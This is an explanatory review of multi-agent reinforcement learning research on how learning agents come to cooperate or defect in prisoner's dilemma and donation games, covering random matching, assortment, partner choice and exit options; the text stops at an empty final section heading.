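# What learning agents need in order to cooperate when they cannot choose partners or check reputations

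## The game, the learners and the two kinds of infrastructure

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Littering and tax evasion are examples. Game theorists have long asked what rational players would do, and biologists have asked which behaviour natural selection would spread. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn side by side from the rewards they collect. Its researchers ask how agents end up behaving if each starts out knowing nothing and adjusts to its own results.

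Agents usually end up defecting when they are paired at random and know nothing of each other's past. Two kinds of infrastructure outside the agents could change that. One gives agents a say in whom they deal with, and the other records what other agents have done. Whether agents can cooperate without either depends on details of the game, the learning rule and how partners meet, and researchers often use the same few terms for rather different set-ups.

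### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a social dilemma between two parties. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and the story of the two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each P. If only one player defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

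The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with only two numbers in it. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Take b = 5 and c = 1 from here on, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in several simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. The agent's own payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
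|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's payoff by exactly 1 in either column, because the agent saves the cost c. The partner's choice changes the agent's payoff by 5. Anything that leads self-interested agents to cooperate therefore has to make the partner's choice depend, sooner or later, on the agent's own. The ratio c/b, here 0.2, measures how strong that dependence has to be, and it appears in many of the theoretical results.

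Published experiments use different payoffs, which matters when comparing them. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, set the payoffs at 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Subtracting 1 from each gives a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a harder case than b = 5 and c = 1. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, raised the payoff for exploiting to 5 and kept the rest. Defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, which no choice of b and c can reproduce.

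### Independent learners

An independent learner updates its behaviour only from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. It starts without knowing the payoffs, does not model its partner's behaviour or intentions, and gives no weight to other agents' rewards.

The commonest learner in this literature uses Q-learning. For every situation it can observe and every action it can take there, the agent stores a number, the Q-value, which is its running estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action now and acting as well as it can afterwards. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

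$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,\big]$$

Here o is what the agent observed, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and o′ is what it observed next. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next round's reward relative to this round's.

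Suppose an agent with learning rate α = 0.1 and discount factor γ = 0.9 remembers the last round with its partner, in which both cooperated. In this situation, it estimates the value of cooperating at 9 and of defecting at 6. It tries defecting, the partner cooperates, and the agent receives 5. Its new situation is "I defected, my partner cooperated", where its best estimate is 4. This experience therefore gives a value of 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6 for defecting, which is 2.6 above the old estimate. The agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 6.26, so it still rates cooperating higher. The reward of 5 doesn't include the effect of any later retaliation by the partner. Retaliation affects the update only through the estimate of 4, which is accurate only if the agent has already experienced what tends to follow such a defection.

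An agent that rates cooperation higher than defection will still sometimes defect, because it has to try actions out. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and picks at random in a share ε of its moves. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, half of the random picks land on the favoured action, so the agent makes the other move in 5% of rounds. If two agents have both settled on cooperation, at least one will still defect in about one round in ten. Leung and Turrini used a smoother scheme, Boltzmann exploration, in which the odds between two actions depend on the gap between their Q-values. At their setting, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated action.

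The discount factor can also be read as the chance that the game continues for another round, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). At γ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, and mutual cooperation from now on is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. At γ = 0.5 it is worth only 8. Experimenters mostly set γ very high. Anastassacos and colleagues used 0.99, Geng and colleagues used 0.999, and Leung and Turrini gave full weight to every round of a 20-round episode. Impatience is therefore a poor explanation for defection in these experiments.

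Q-learning provably finds the best course of action if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate is suitable. But the proof assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules, which isn't true when it includes other learners. While one agent is learning how its partners respond, those partners are changing their responses, so earlier experience may mislead it. Anastassacos and colleagues dealt with this crudely, by having each agent discard its stored experience after every episode and train only on the latest one.

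Policy-gradient learners keep no table of estimates. Each holds a probability of cooperating, x, and after each episode makes the moves that preceded high rewards more likely. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a version in which the average speed of change is proportional to x²(1 − x)² times the difference in return between cooperating and defecting. An agent that cooperates 1% of the time therefore learns about 600 times more slowly than one that cooperates 50% of the time, even if the difference in return is the same for both. Actor-critic learners, which Geng and colleagues also study, combine a policy of this kind with a table of estimated values that guides its updates.

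### Meeting again, remembering, reading a record, choosing

Four things that could help such agents are easy to run together, because most experiments supply several of them at once.

An agent may meet the same partner again because an experimenter has fixed the pairs, because random matching happens to bring back its last partner (about one time in 19 in a population of 20), or because the agents themselves choose to stay together. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the usual model, in which an outside probability determines whether an interaction repeats, with one in which either party can end it and look for a new partner.

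In direct reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner treated it. This requires agents to meet repeatedly and remember their own encounters. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* gives limited memory as one reason why direct reciprocity becomes problematic in larger populations. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues built a condition in which each agent remembered the last thing every other agent had done to it but could not see what those agents did to third parties.

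A record of a stranger's conduct lets an agent judge that stranger without having met it before. This makes indirect reciprocity possible, which means treating a partner according to how it treated others. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* presents this as a main mechanism for cooperation when the same two players never meet twice. In the reputation model of Geng and colleagues, every agent carries a label, good or bad. A partner sees the label with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. The rule that turns an observed action into a new label is called a social norm in this literature. The simplest norm, image scoring, gives a good label for cooperating and a bad one for defecting, regardless of who the recipient was. An agent that refuses to help a partner with a bad label therefore gets a bad label itself. Richer norms avoid this by also taking the recipient's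 reputation into account.

Agents can also have a say in whom they meet, and this can be strong or weak. In Anastassacos and colleagues' version of partner choice, each agent looks at the last move of every other agent and picks one to play with. The chosen agent cannot refuse, and a popular one plays several times in a round. The exit option that Leung and Turrini studied gives an agent much less control. Before each round, both partners decide whether to stay. If either chooses to leave, both join a pool of agents that are paired at random, so an agent that leaves may get the same partner back.

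Both of these experiments also include a record of past moves. With partner choice, agents use the record to choose their partners. With the exit option, an agent in Leung and Turrini's algorithm sees its new partner's last move before playing, although the partner made that move against someone else. The table shows the arrangements in their pure forms and notes where experiments depart from them.

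| Arrangement | Who decides on the pairing | What an agent knows of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | Chance, every round | Nothing |
| Fixed pairs | The experimenter, once | What the two of them did in earlier rounds |
| Exit option | Either partner can end it; chance supplies the next one | The present partner's moves; of a new partner nothing, or its last move |
| Partner choice | The agent that picks; the other may have no right to refuse | Recent moves of all candidates, or only its own dealings with them |
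| Reputation | Chance, every round | A label or record that strangers can read |

### Strategies with names

An agent that can leave its partner needs two rules, one for its moves in the game and one for its partners. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) treats these rules as linked parts of a single strategy. The first four entries below cover moves, and the last covers partners.

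- Always defect and always cooperate take no notice of what the partner does.
- Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last observed action.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and defects for ever after.
- Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. In the donation game this amounts to repeating one's move after a payoff of 5 or 4 and changing it after 0 or −1.
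- Out-for-Tat leaves after the partner defects and stays after it cooperates.

Three of these rules respond differently when one of two cooperating partners defects by accident, as exploring learners regularly do. Two Tit-for-Tat players then take turns exploiting each other, each earning 5 one round and −1 the next, until another accident breaks the pattern. If slips continue at any low rate, their long-run average falls to 2 a round, the same as if both chose by coin toss. Two grim-trigger players end up earning 0 a round and stay there. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the player who slipped earns 5 and defects again, while the victim earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch back, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the slip.

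Tit-for-Tat is defined as copying the other player's "last observed action". If an agent in the learning experiments copies a stranger's most recent move, it is responding to something the stranger did to a third party. The learned rule therefore works as indirect reciprocity, although it has the name and form of Tit-for-Tat.

Definitions of Out-for-Tat vary a little too. In Russell and colleagues' version, a pair stays together if and only if both cooperated, while in Leung and Turrini's, each player considers only what the partner did. The two versions are equivalent when both partners follow the rule, because anyone whose partner defected leaves, but they differ when only one follows it. Two simpler rules, always stay and always switch, serve as comparisons. If everyone always switches, matching is random again.

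### Four views of what is missing

Researchers on partner selection hold that agents must have some say in whom they deal with, even if it is only the freedom to walk away. Those who study indirect reciprocity hold that a readable record of past conduct is enough, even if partners are assigned at random. Others hold that repeated contact, with the same partner or with an environment that shows traces of earlier behaviour, can replace both partner choice and records. Still others would change the learner instead, by giving it some concern for others' rewards or, as in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, by having it take into account that its partner is learning too.

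## Why learners defect when partners are assigned at random

All four views accept the same arithmetic. Suppose a share p of a large population cooperates and each agent is paired at random. An agent that cooperates receives 5 with probability p and always loses 1, so it earns 5p − 1 on average. An agent that defects earns 5p on average. Defecting therefore earns 1 more on average, whatever the value of p.

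The average payoff across the population is 4p, where p is the fraction of agents that cooperate. When an agent switches from cooperation to defection, it gains 1 and its partners lose 5, so the average falls from 4 towards 0 as more agents switch. But whatever the value of p, defectors earn more than cooperators, so an independent learner's rewards always favour defecting.

Cooperators do slightly worse in small populations, because no agent can meet itself. With 10 cooperators in a population of 20, a cooperator has 9 cooperators among its 19 possible partners and a defector has 10, so cooperators earn about 1.26 less than defectors. A single agent choosing between the two moves still earns exactly 1 less by cooperating, since its possible partners are the same 19 agents either way.

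With random partners, defecting is the better choice even for a patient agent. Let V be the value of everything from the next round on. Cooperating now is worth 5p − 1 + γV and defecting now is worth 5p + γV. V is the same in both because the next partner is drawn at random and doesn't know what happened in this round. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more, whether the agent ignores the future (γ = 0) or has γ = 0.999. Anastassacos and colleagues give the same explanation for the start of their partner-choice runs. Agents had not yet learned whom to pick, so each encounter was in effect independent of the last. Cooperating brought no future reward, and almost all agents learned to defect, as they did throughout the control runs with random matching.

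This assumes that one agent's move has no noticeable effect on how the rest of the population behaves, which is only roughly true in a population of 20. The victim of a defection may start defecting against others, and the first defector may eventually suffer some defections as a result. But an independent learner would probably not detect this effect, because it would arrive late, through several other agents, and mixed in with the consequences of everyone else's moves.

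### What would make cooperation pay

Now drop the assumption that chance alone decides whom an agent meets. Write P(C|C) for the chance that the partner cooperates given that the agent does, and P(C|D) for that chance given that the agent defects. Cooperating earns b·P(C|C) − c and defecting earns b·P(C|D). Cooperation therefore pays only if

$$b\,\big[P(C\mid C)-P(C\mid D)\big] > c$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, the difference between the two chances must exceed 0.2, but random matching makes it zero.

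| Partner cooperates if the agent cooperates | Partner cooperates if the agent defects | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 95% | 80% | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| 60% | 35% | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The overall level of cooperation doesn't determine which move is better. In the second row, almost everyone cooperates with everyone, yet defecting is still the better move. In the last row, cooperation is rare, but cooperating is the better move because defectors receive no cooperation.

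The required difference depends on the payoffs. It is 33 points in the game that Anastassacos and colleagues used. The hardest game in Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini's *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* is equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and it requires 50 points. If the payoffs don't fit a donation game, there is no single threshold. With the payoffs in Leung and Turrini's study of the exit option, an agent whose defections never meet cooperation would need its cooperation to meet cooperation in more than a third of rounds. If its defections met cooperation in a quarter of rounds, it would need more than two thirds. If they met cooperation in half of rounds, the agent would only break even by cooperating, even with a partner certain to return its cooperation.

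The difference between the two chances is a measure of assortment, an idea from evolutionary biology. In *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982) tried to explain how social behaviour gets started. A lone cooperator among defectors helps others and gets no help in return, so it is hard to see how cooperators could spread. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza traced this difficulty to game theorists' tacit assumption that encounters are random, and argued that such randomness seems to be rare in nature.

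*The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* develops the idea for individuals who always cooperate or always defect. It defines an index of assortativity, a, as the bracketed difference in the inequality above. Because each meeting between a cooperator and a defector counts once for each type, the index implies that an individual meets its own type with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. If a = 0.3 and only 10% of the population cooperates, cooperators meet other cooperators 37% of the time and earn 0.85, while defectors meet cooperators 7% of the time and earn 0.35, so cooperators can gain ground even when they are rare.

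The same paper connects the index to Hamilton's theory of kin selection, in which genetic relatedness plays the role of the index. Relatedness is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between cousins, so at b = 5 and c = 1 it exceeds the threshold of 0.2 for siblings but not for cousins. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, treat kinship as only one source of assortment and call assortment the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) point out in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* that, with enough assortment, cooperation can evolve even if the game is played once.

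For a learner to cooperate, its partner's cooperation has to depend on what the learner itself does. A correlation between fixed types can be enough in an evolving population, but not for a learner. Suppose an experimenter sorts agents by their past habits, pairs cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors, and never changes the pairs. Cooperators earn 4 and defectors earn 0, so cooperators would spread in an evolving population, where success depends on how the payoffs of different individuals compare. But a learner can change its move, so it compares the payoffs of its own two moves. If it defects against its cooperative partner, it earns 5 instead of 4, and the experimenter still leaves the pair together.

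### Counting later rounds

Because moves are simultaneous, an agent's move cannot affect its partner's move in the same round, but it can affect later ones. Let Δₖ be the amount by which cooperating now, rather than defecting, raises the chance that the agent meets cooperation k rounds later. If the agent's own later moves stay the same, cooperation pays when

$$b\,\big(\gamma\Delta_1+\gamma^2\Delta_2+\gamma^3\Delta_3+\dots\big) > c$$

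Against a Tit-for-Tat partner, Δ₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, so cooperating is worthwhile if γ exceeds c/b, here 0.2. A small effect can also be enough if it lasts. At γ = 0.9, if cooperating raises the chance that partners cooperate by 5 percentage points in each of the next ten rounds, it brings in about 1.5, more than the cost of 1.

Against a grim-trigger partner, an agent that defected once would keep defecting, since it gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that will defect forever. Cooperating earns 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − γ), while defecting earns 5 once and then nothing. Cooperating is again better if γ exceeds 0.2, and Geng and colleagues derive the same bound for Q-learners. A long horizon therefore multiplies any effect an agent has on its later partners, but under random matching every Δₖ is zero, so a longer horizon adds no incentive to cooperate.

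### Always switching and always staying

Russell and colleagues proved a theorem on this point for policy-gradient learners. Each agent in their model has a single probability of cooperating, x, which it uses in every round with every partner. In each episode, one agent plays H rounds and then updates its x by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that credits each move with all the reward that came after it in the episode. The payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to every entry, so the differences between them are unchanged.

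Cooperating instead of defecting in a given round lowers the agent's payoff by c in that round. Whichever move it makes, it cooperates with the same probability x in the remaining rounds, so the payoff it gives up by cooperating in those rounds cancels out. The only other difference in its payoff is b times the change in how often its later partners are expected to cooperate.

If pairs always switch, the next partner is a new draw from the population, and its expected cooperation is the population average. If pairs always stay, the agent keeps its current partner, which cooperates with its own fixed probability. In both cases, the agent's action doesn't affect how likely its partner in the next round is to cooperate, so the remaining term is zero. Each of the H rounds contributes a loss of c, so the total difference over the episode is −Hc, or −20 for 20 rounds with c = 1.

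For an episode of two rounds, the average rate of learning becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -4\alpha c\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where α is the learning rate. The right-hand side is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so x falls wherever it starts, and no intermediate value exists at which it could come to rest. Russell and colleagues solve the equation and show that x approaches 0 from every such starting point. Since each agent follows the same equation, the whole population converges to pure defection regardless of the initial mix.

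Learners may take a long time to defect. According to the solution, an agent takes as long to fall from 99% cooperation to 50% as from 50% to 1%. The fall from 10% to 1% takes about seven times as long as the fall from 50% to 10%. An experiment that ends early can therefore show a good deal of cooperation that is still declining.

The theorem describes average updates, but real learners update on small random samples, so Russell and colleagues checked it against 30 simulations of 1,000 agents over five million episodes, or about 5,000 updates per agent. Initial cooperation rates varied around one half. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.1 and raised its partner's by 3. Defection still took over under both rules, even in this very mild social dilemma.

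The "always stay" half of the theorem shows that keeping pairs together cannot by itself sustain cooperation among agents that each have a single probability of cooperating, because such agents cannot respond to their partners. It does not show that repeated contact is useless for other agents. Tit-for-Tat needs at least two probabilities, one for after the partner cooperated and one for after it defected. If the partner had those, the agent's move would affect the next round and Δ₁ would no longer be zero. The result also does not cover Out-for-Tat, because under that rule the agent's own move helps decide whether it keeps its partner. This can favour cooperation if cooperation rates differ enough across the population.

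Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini found something similar with a different way of updating behaviour. They placed 1,000 agents on a network with about 30 neighbours each. Each agent played the same move against all its neighbours and sometimes copied a neighbour, more often one with a higher payoff. On a fixed network, the results matched those known for populations in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, where defection takes over in the prisoner's dilemma. Copying can in principle produce assortment on such a network, because agents come to resemble their neighbours. But the usual rule of thumb is that this favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours, and b/c was 2 in the hardest case. Independent learners do not copy anyone, so they lack even this source of assortment.

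### What makes learning harder still

Anastassacos and colleagues name three main difficulties for reinforcement learning in social dilemmas: incentive misalignment, non-stationarity and credit assignment. Under random matching, incentive misalignment (the payoff gap) is enough on its own to cause defection, and even a flawless learner would defect, sooner than a flawed one. The other two difficulties matter once circumstances have changed so that cooperation could benefit the agents.

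Non-stationarity arises when an agent's partners are also learning, so their behavior keeps changing. Two Q-learners in a fixed pair, each remembering the last round, can cooperate in theory. But if their initial estimates are arbitrary and their moves close to random, each agent sees its partner cooperate about half the time, whatever happened before. Cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2.5, and neither move affects what the partner does next. Both agents therefore learn to defect, which is the right response to their experience so far.

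Each agent's partner stops cooperating before the agent can learn how that partner responds to cooperation. If both agents now favour defection and explore at a rate of ε = 0.1, each cooperates in only 5% of rounds. Cooperating then earns −0.75 on average, compared with 0.25 for defecting. An agent can learn that cooperation brings a return only if its partner already reciprocates, and erratic early play gives neither agent much reason to start reciprocating.

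Discarding old experience keeps an agent's estimates up to date but leaves it with less data. Methods that learn about the joint actions of all agents address the problem more directly, but Anastassacos and colleagues rejected them because the computation becomes infeasible in large populations with many states and actions.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier move led to a later reward. Defecting gains an agent 1 immediately, but the loss it causes comes later, among payoffs that vary by 5 depending on what the partner does. If the partner cooperates at random half the time, its moves alone give each round's payoff a standard deviation of 2.5. An agent would then need to try each move about 50 times to estimate a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. If it credited the first move of a 20-round episode with everything that followed, as REINFORCE does, it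 would need to try each move roughly 1,000 times. A partner that is also learning would probably change its behavior before then.

More data doesn't always stop learners from defecting, because an agent can only learn from consequences that appear in the experience it trains on. If it defects in one episode and its partner becomes less cooperative after training on that episode, the resulting loss comes in the next episode, where nothing links it to the defection. Anastassacos and colleagues say that the true return of an action depends partly on what the other agents learn from it.

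### No cooperative outcome, or one that nobody finds

Learners may end up defecting because no stable cooperative outcome exists, or because one exists but they did not find it.

Geng and colleagues test whether an outcome is stable by checking whether, when every agent follows it, the prescribed move earns strictly more over time than the alternative in each situation an agent can observe. If it does, small errors in the agents' estimates correct themselves. In the one-shot donation game, only mutual defection passes this test, at any exploration rate. Cooperation sometimes appears in that game because the agents explore too little. Better learning cannot make it stable, so something else has to change, such as how agents meet, what they know or which rewards they care about.

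By contrast, cooperative strategies can pass the test in a fixed pair that remembers both players' last moves. At b = 5 and c = 1, grim trigger passes if γ exceeds 0.2, and win-stay-lose-shift passes if γ exceeds 0.25. Always defecting also passes. Which outcome the agents reach depends on their initial estimates and on chance, so changing those estimates or how the agents explore might be enough to get them to cooperate.

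Either failure could explain why a run that starts from scratch ends in defection. Starting the agents in the cooperative outcome is a more informative test. If they drift away from it, it was not stable under those conditions. If they stay, but agents that start from scratch never get there, the problem is that their search fails to find it.

Without such a test, it is easy to misjudge why learners defect. Anastassacos and colleagues report that two Q-learners playing each other repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.99, both learned to defect every time. They may have had no stable way to cooperate. If they saw only the partner's last move, as the agents in the population experiments did, they could learn just four rules: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat and its reverse. Against Tit-for-Tat, an agent does better to always cooperate, because this avoids the alternating retaliation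 that follows a slip. Against a partner that always cooperates, it does better to defect. No cooperative pair of these rules is therefore stable. If each agent had also remembered its own last move, the two could have learned win-stay-lose-shift, which is stable at those payoffs and that discount factor.

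## The view that agents must be able to choose or leave partners

Under random matching, nothing an agent does affects whom it meets next. Researchers on partner selection propose letting agents choose or leave partners, without changing the learners themselves. They add nothing to the rewards and don't require agents to care about each other or predict each other's learning. If cooperating makes an agent sufficiently more likely to get a cooperative partner, a purely self-interested learner should come to cooperate.

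The best argument for this view is that every agent gains by preferring cooperative partners. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperative partner is worth 5 more than a defecting one to both a cooperator (4 instead of −1) and a defector (5 instead of 0). Defectors therefore have as much reason as cooperators to look for cooperative partners, and they can learn to do so before anyone has learned to cooperate. In a fixed pair, by contrast, neither agent gains by cooperating until the other reciprocates.

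Leaving also lets cooperators protect themselves without defecting. Tit-for-Tat can start a long exchange of retaliation, whereas an agent that walks away can keep cooperating with everyone it meets.

### Picking a partner by its last move

Most later studies of learning agents start from an experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. Twenty Q-learners chose partners based on the partners' last moves, then played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent picked one partner a round, so agents played two games a round on average, but a popular agent could play many and an agent nobody picked played only one.

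Each agent had two neural networks, one for picking partners and one for playing. Picking itself earned no reward, so an agent could learn whom to pick only from the payoffs of the games that followed. Agents picked a random partner 10% of the time and made a random move 5% of the time.

Averaged over 14 runs, the populations went through four phases. For roughly the first 2,500 episodes, agents learned to defect.

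In the second phase, the agents learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and defected against them. Such partners exist even in a population of committed defectors, because 5% of moves are random. A defector therefore cooperates by accident in 2.5% of its games, and at least one of 20 agents will have cooperated on its last move about 40% of the time. Mutual defection fell steeply and exploitation replaced it. Most agents still defected, but cooperators now played more games than anyone else.

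Exploitation began to fall steeply around episode 5,000, as agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Mutual cooperation was rising steadily by episode 7,500 and overtook exploitation as the most common outcome at episode 10,000, when 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. From about episode 15,000, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played Tit-for-Tat. The control runs with random pairing never got beyond the first phase.

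The retaliation in Tit-for-Tat is easy to explain, because defecting against a defector immediately yields 1 instead of 0. Cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 instead of 4, and partner choice helps make up for that loss. A cooperative last move attracts more partners and leads those that play Tit-for-Tat to cooperate. Each extra game of mutual cooperation yields 3, so one such game for every three cooperative moves is enough to make up for the loss.

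Agents that always cooperated, rather than those playing Tit-for-Tat, earned the most in the later phases. When a Tit-for-Tat agent punished a defector, its own last move showed as a defection, so other agents picked it less often. Image scoring has the same flaw. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and left the punishing to others. But if too few agents punished, defectors could exploit the cooperators again. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on having enough agents that exclude defectors, even though these agents lose some reward by doing so.

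The result also depends on how much the agents explore. Raising the exploration rate moved the population through the phases faster but left it less cooperative at the end, because accidental defections do more harm once everyone cooperates. If the rate was too low, agents did not reach a cooperative outcome even with twice as many episodes. A single fixed rate is therefore a compromise between getting cooperation started and maintaining it.

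### The price of choosing

Leung and Turrini object that this kind of choice rests on two restrictive assumptions: that agents can see what everyone in the population did last, and that they can pick any partner without its consent. The first requirement grows with the population. Each round, an agent has to compare 19 last moves in a group of 20, but 999 in a group of 1,000.

Being able to refuse partners could not have raised an agent's earnings in the experiment, because the lowest payoff was 0, which is also what an agent gets for not playing.

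This makes the result less general. Treating the game as a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 subtracts 1 from every payoff, which would make no difference if all agents played equally often, but here popular agents play more games. With the lower payoffs, an agent that always cooperated would lose 1 whenever an exploiter picked it, and in the second phase most of the agents picking partners were exploiters. In the actual runs it earned 0 from those games, and Anastassacos and colleagues report that the most popular cooperators earned about as much as everyone else early in training. Cooperation might not have survived the second phase if being popular had lowered an agent's total payoff.

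In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) did let agents refuse partners. They placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each had four neighbours. In every round, each agent decided which neighbours it was willing to play with, and two neighbours played only if both were willing. An agent made the same move against all the neighbours it played. As in the earlier experiment, each agent had one network for selecting partners and another for playing, but it could remember the last four rounds.

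Agents received 1 for mutual cooperation, a temptation payoff T for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Almost all agents cooperated when T was 1.2 or lower. At T = 1.2, two neighbouring cooperators played each other 77% of the time, compared with 45% for two neighbouring defectors. Clusters of cooperators formed and then expanded.

Cooperation broke down quickly as the temptation grew. About 99% of agents cooperated at T = 1.20, but only 29% did at T = 1.26. Longer memory helped sustain cooperation in this range. Agents that remembered four rounds still cooperated widely at T = 1.22, but among agents that used only the latest round, cooperation fell from 64% at T = 1.20 to 19% at T = 1.22.

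These runs show that cooperation can develop when partners must agree to play, but the conditions were easy. Defecting gained an agent only 0.2 against a cooperator at T = 1.2, and nothing against a defector. Being exploited gave the same payoff as not playing, so here too a cooperator lost nothing by accepting a defector. The agents were also not fully independent learners, because training compared the payoff of an agent's move with the average payoff of the other move across the population. A better test of consent would use a game in which being exploited is worse than not playing.

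### Leaving without choosing

An exit option largely avoids both of Leung and Turrini's objections. An agent needs to look only at its own partner, and either partner can end the relationship. Every agent also plays exactly once a round, so adding a constant to the payoffs no longer makes popularity more or less attractive.

Evolutionary modellers had studied such options before, but they usually fixed the rule for keeping or leaving partners in advance. In a model that Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts published in 2006, agents kept their cooperative neighbours and tended to replace defecting ones with random strangers. Cooperation took over if agents replaced neighbours quickly enough. Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied pairs under an imposed Out-for-Tat rule and found partial cooperation.

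A rough calculation shows why being able to leave partners can support cooperation without making it universal. Suppose a cooperator gives up c = 1 each round to give its partner b = 5, the game lasts 20 rounds, and everyone leaves a partner that defects. Suppose also that a constant share q of strangers cooperate. A defector has a new partner every round and earns 5q a round on average, or 100q in total. A cooperator loses 1 a round until it meets another cooperator, and from then on it earns 4 a round.

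At q = 10%, the cooperator earns about 40 over the 20 rounds and the defector earns 10. The cooperator does better for any q between about 2.5% and 79%. Below that range, the cooperator spends too long searching, and above it, the defector earns more by exploiting one partner after another. Exit should therefore protect a cooperative minority but also let some defectors persist in a mostly cooperative population.

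Leung and Turrini asked whether agents would learn to leave defectors if nobody imposed the rule. They gave 20 Q-learners the exit option in episodes of 20 rounds. Each agent saw its partner's last move both before deciding whether to leave and before deciding how to play. The payoffs matched those of the partner-choice experiment, except that defecting against a cooperator gave 5.

Agents again first learned to defect, in about 500 episodes, while changing partners most of the time. By about episode 3,000, many had learned either to stay with cooperators and leave defectors or to stay with any partner, but most still defected in the game itself. Between episodes 3,000 and 20,000, these two rules for partners became dominant, and agents began to learn Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% cooperated. In longer runs, cooperation levelled off at around 85%.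 With random matching, defection quickly became dominant.

Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat is much easier to learn than Tit-for-Tat. An agent gets a high payoff from staying with a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector, because a replacement is unlikely to be worse. It can therefore learn the rule from its own immediate experience, even while it is still defecting.

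Once many agents follow the rule, cooperators find each other and stay together, earning 60 per episode. After a single round, a defector loses any cooperative partner that follows Out-for-Tat. To match a steady cooperator's 3 per round, it would have to find a cooperating stranger at least half the time. This becomes harder as cooperators pair off, leaving mostly defectors in the pool, and as more agents learn Tit-for-Tat. A new partner using Tit-for-Tat can see that the defector has just defected and will defect in turn.

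Some agents kept their partner even after it defected, to their own disadvantage. Leung and Turrini call this rule "zealot" partner selection. It remained common alongside Out-for-Tat until the end of training.

Staying with a partner who defects can be useful because good partners also make mistakes. If two cooperators each defect by accident in 5% of rounds and return to the pool after any defection, only about one pair in seven lasts all 20 rounds.

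Staying also lets an agent retaliate against a partner that defected, which it cannot do if it leaves. If the agent plays Tit-for-Tat, the defector loses a payoff soon afterwards in the same episode and can learn to connect the loss with its own defection. But any defector it meets can keep exploiting an agent that always stays and always cooperates, so the zealot rule probably helps cooperation only when enough of its followers retaliate.

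When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat on every agent, cooperation rose faster and levelled off earlier than when agents had to discover the rule, but it ended at a similar level of just over 80%. They are less sure that the result would hold under other exploration schemes. Boltzmann exploration helped cooperative pairs to stabilise, whereas a fixed rate of random moves might keep breaking them up.

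Letting agents leave their partners only partly addresses the objection about information, because agents still saw the last move a new partner had made against someone else. Researchers disagree about how much of the result depends on agents seeing that move.

### Cutting ties on a network

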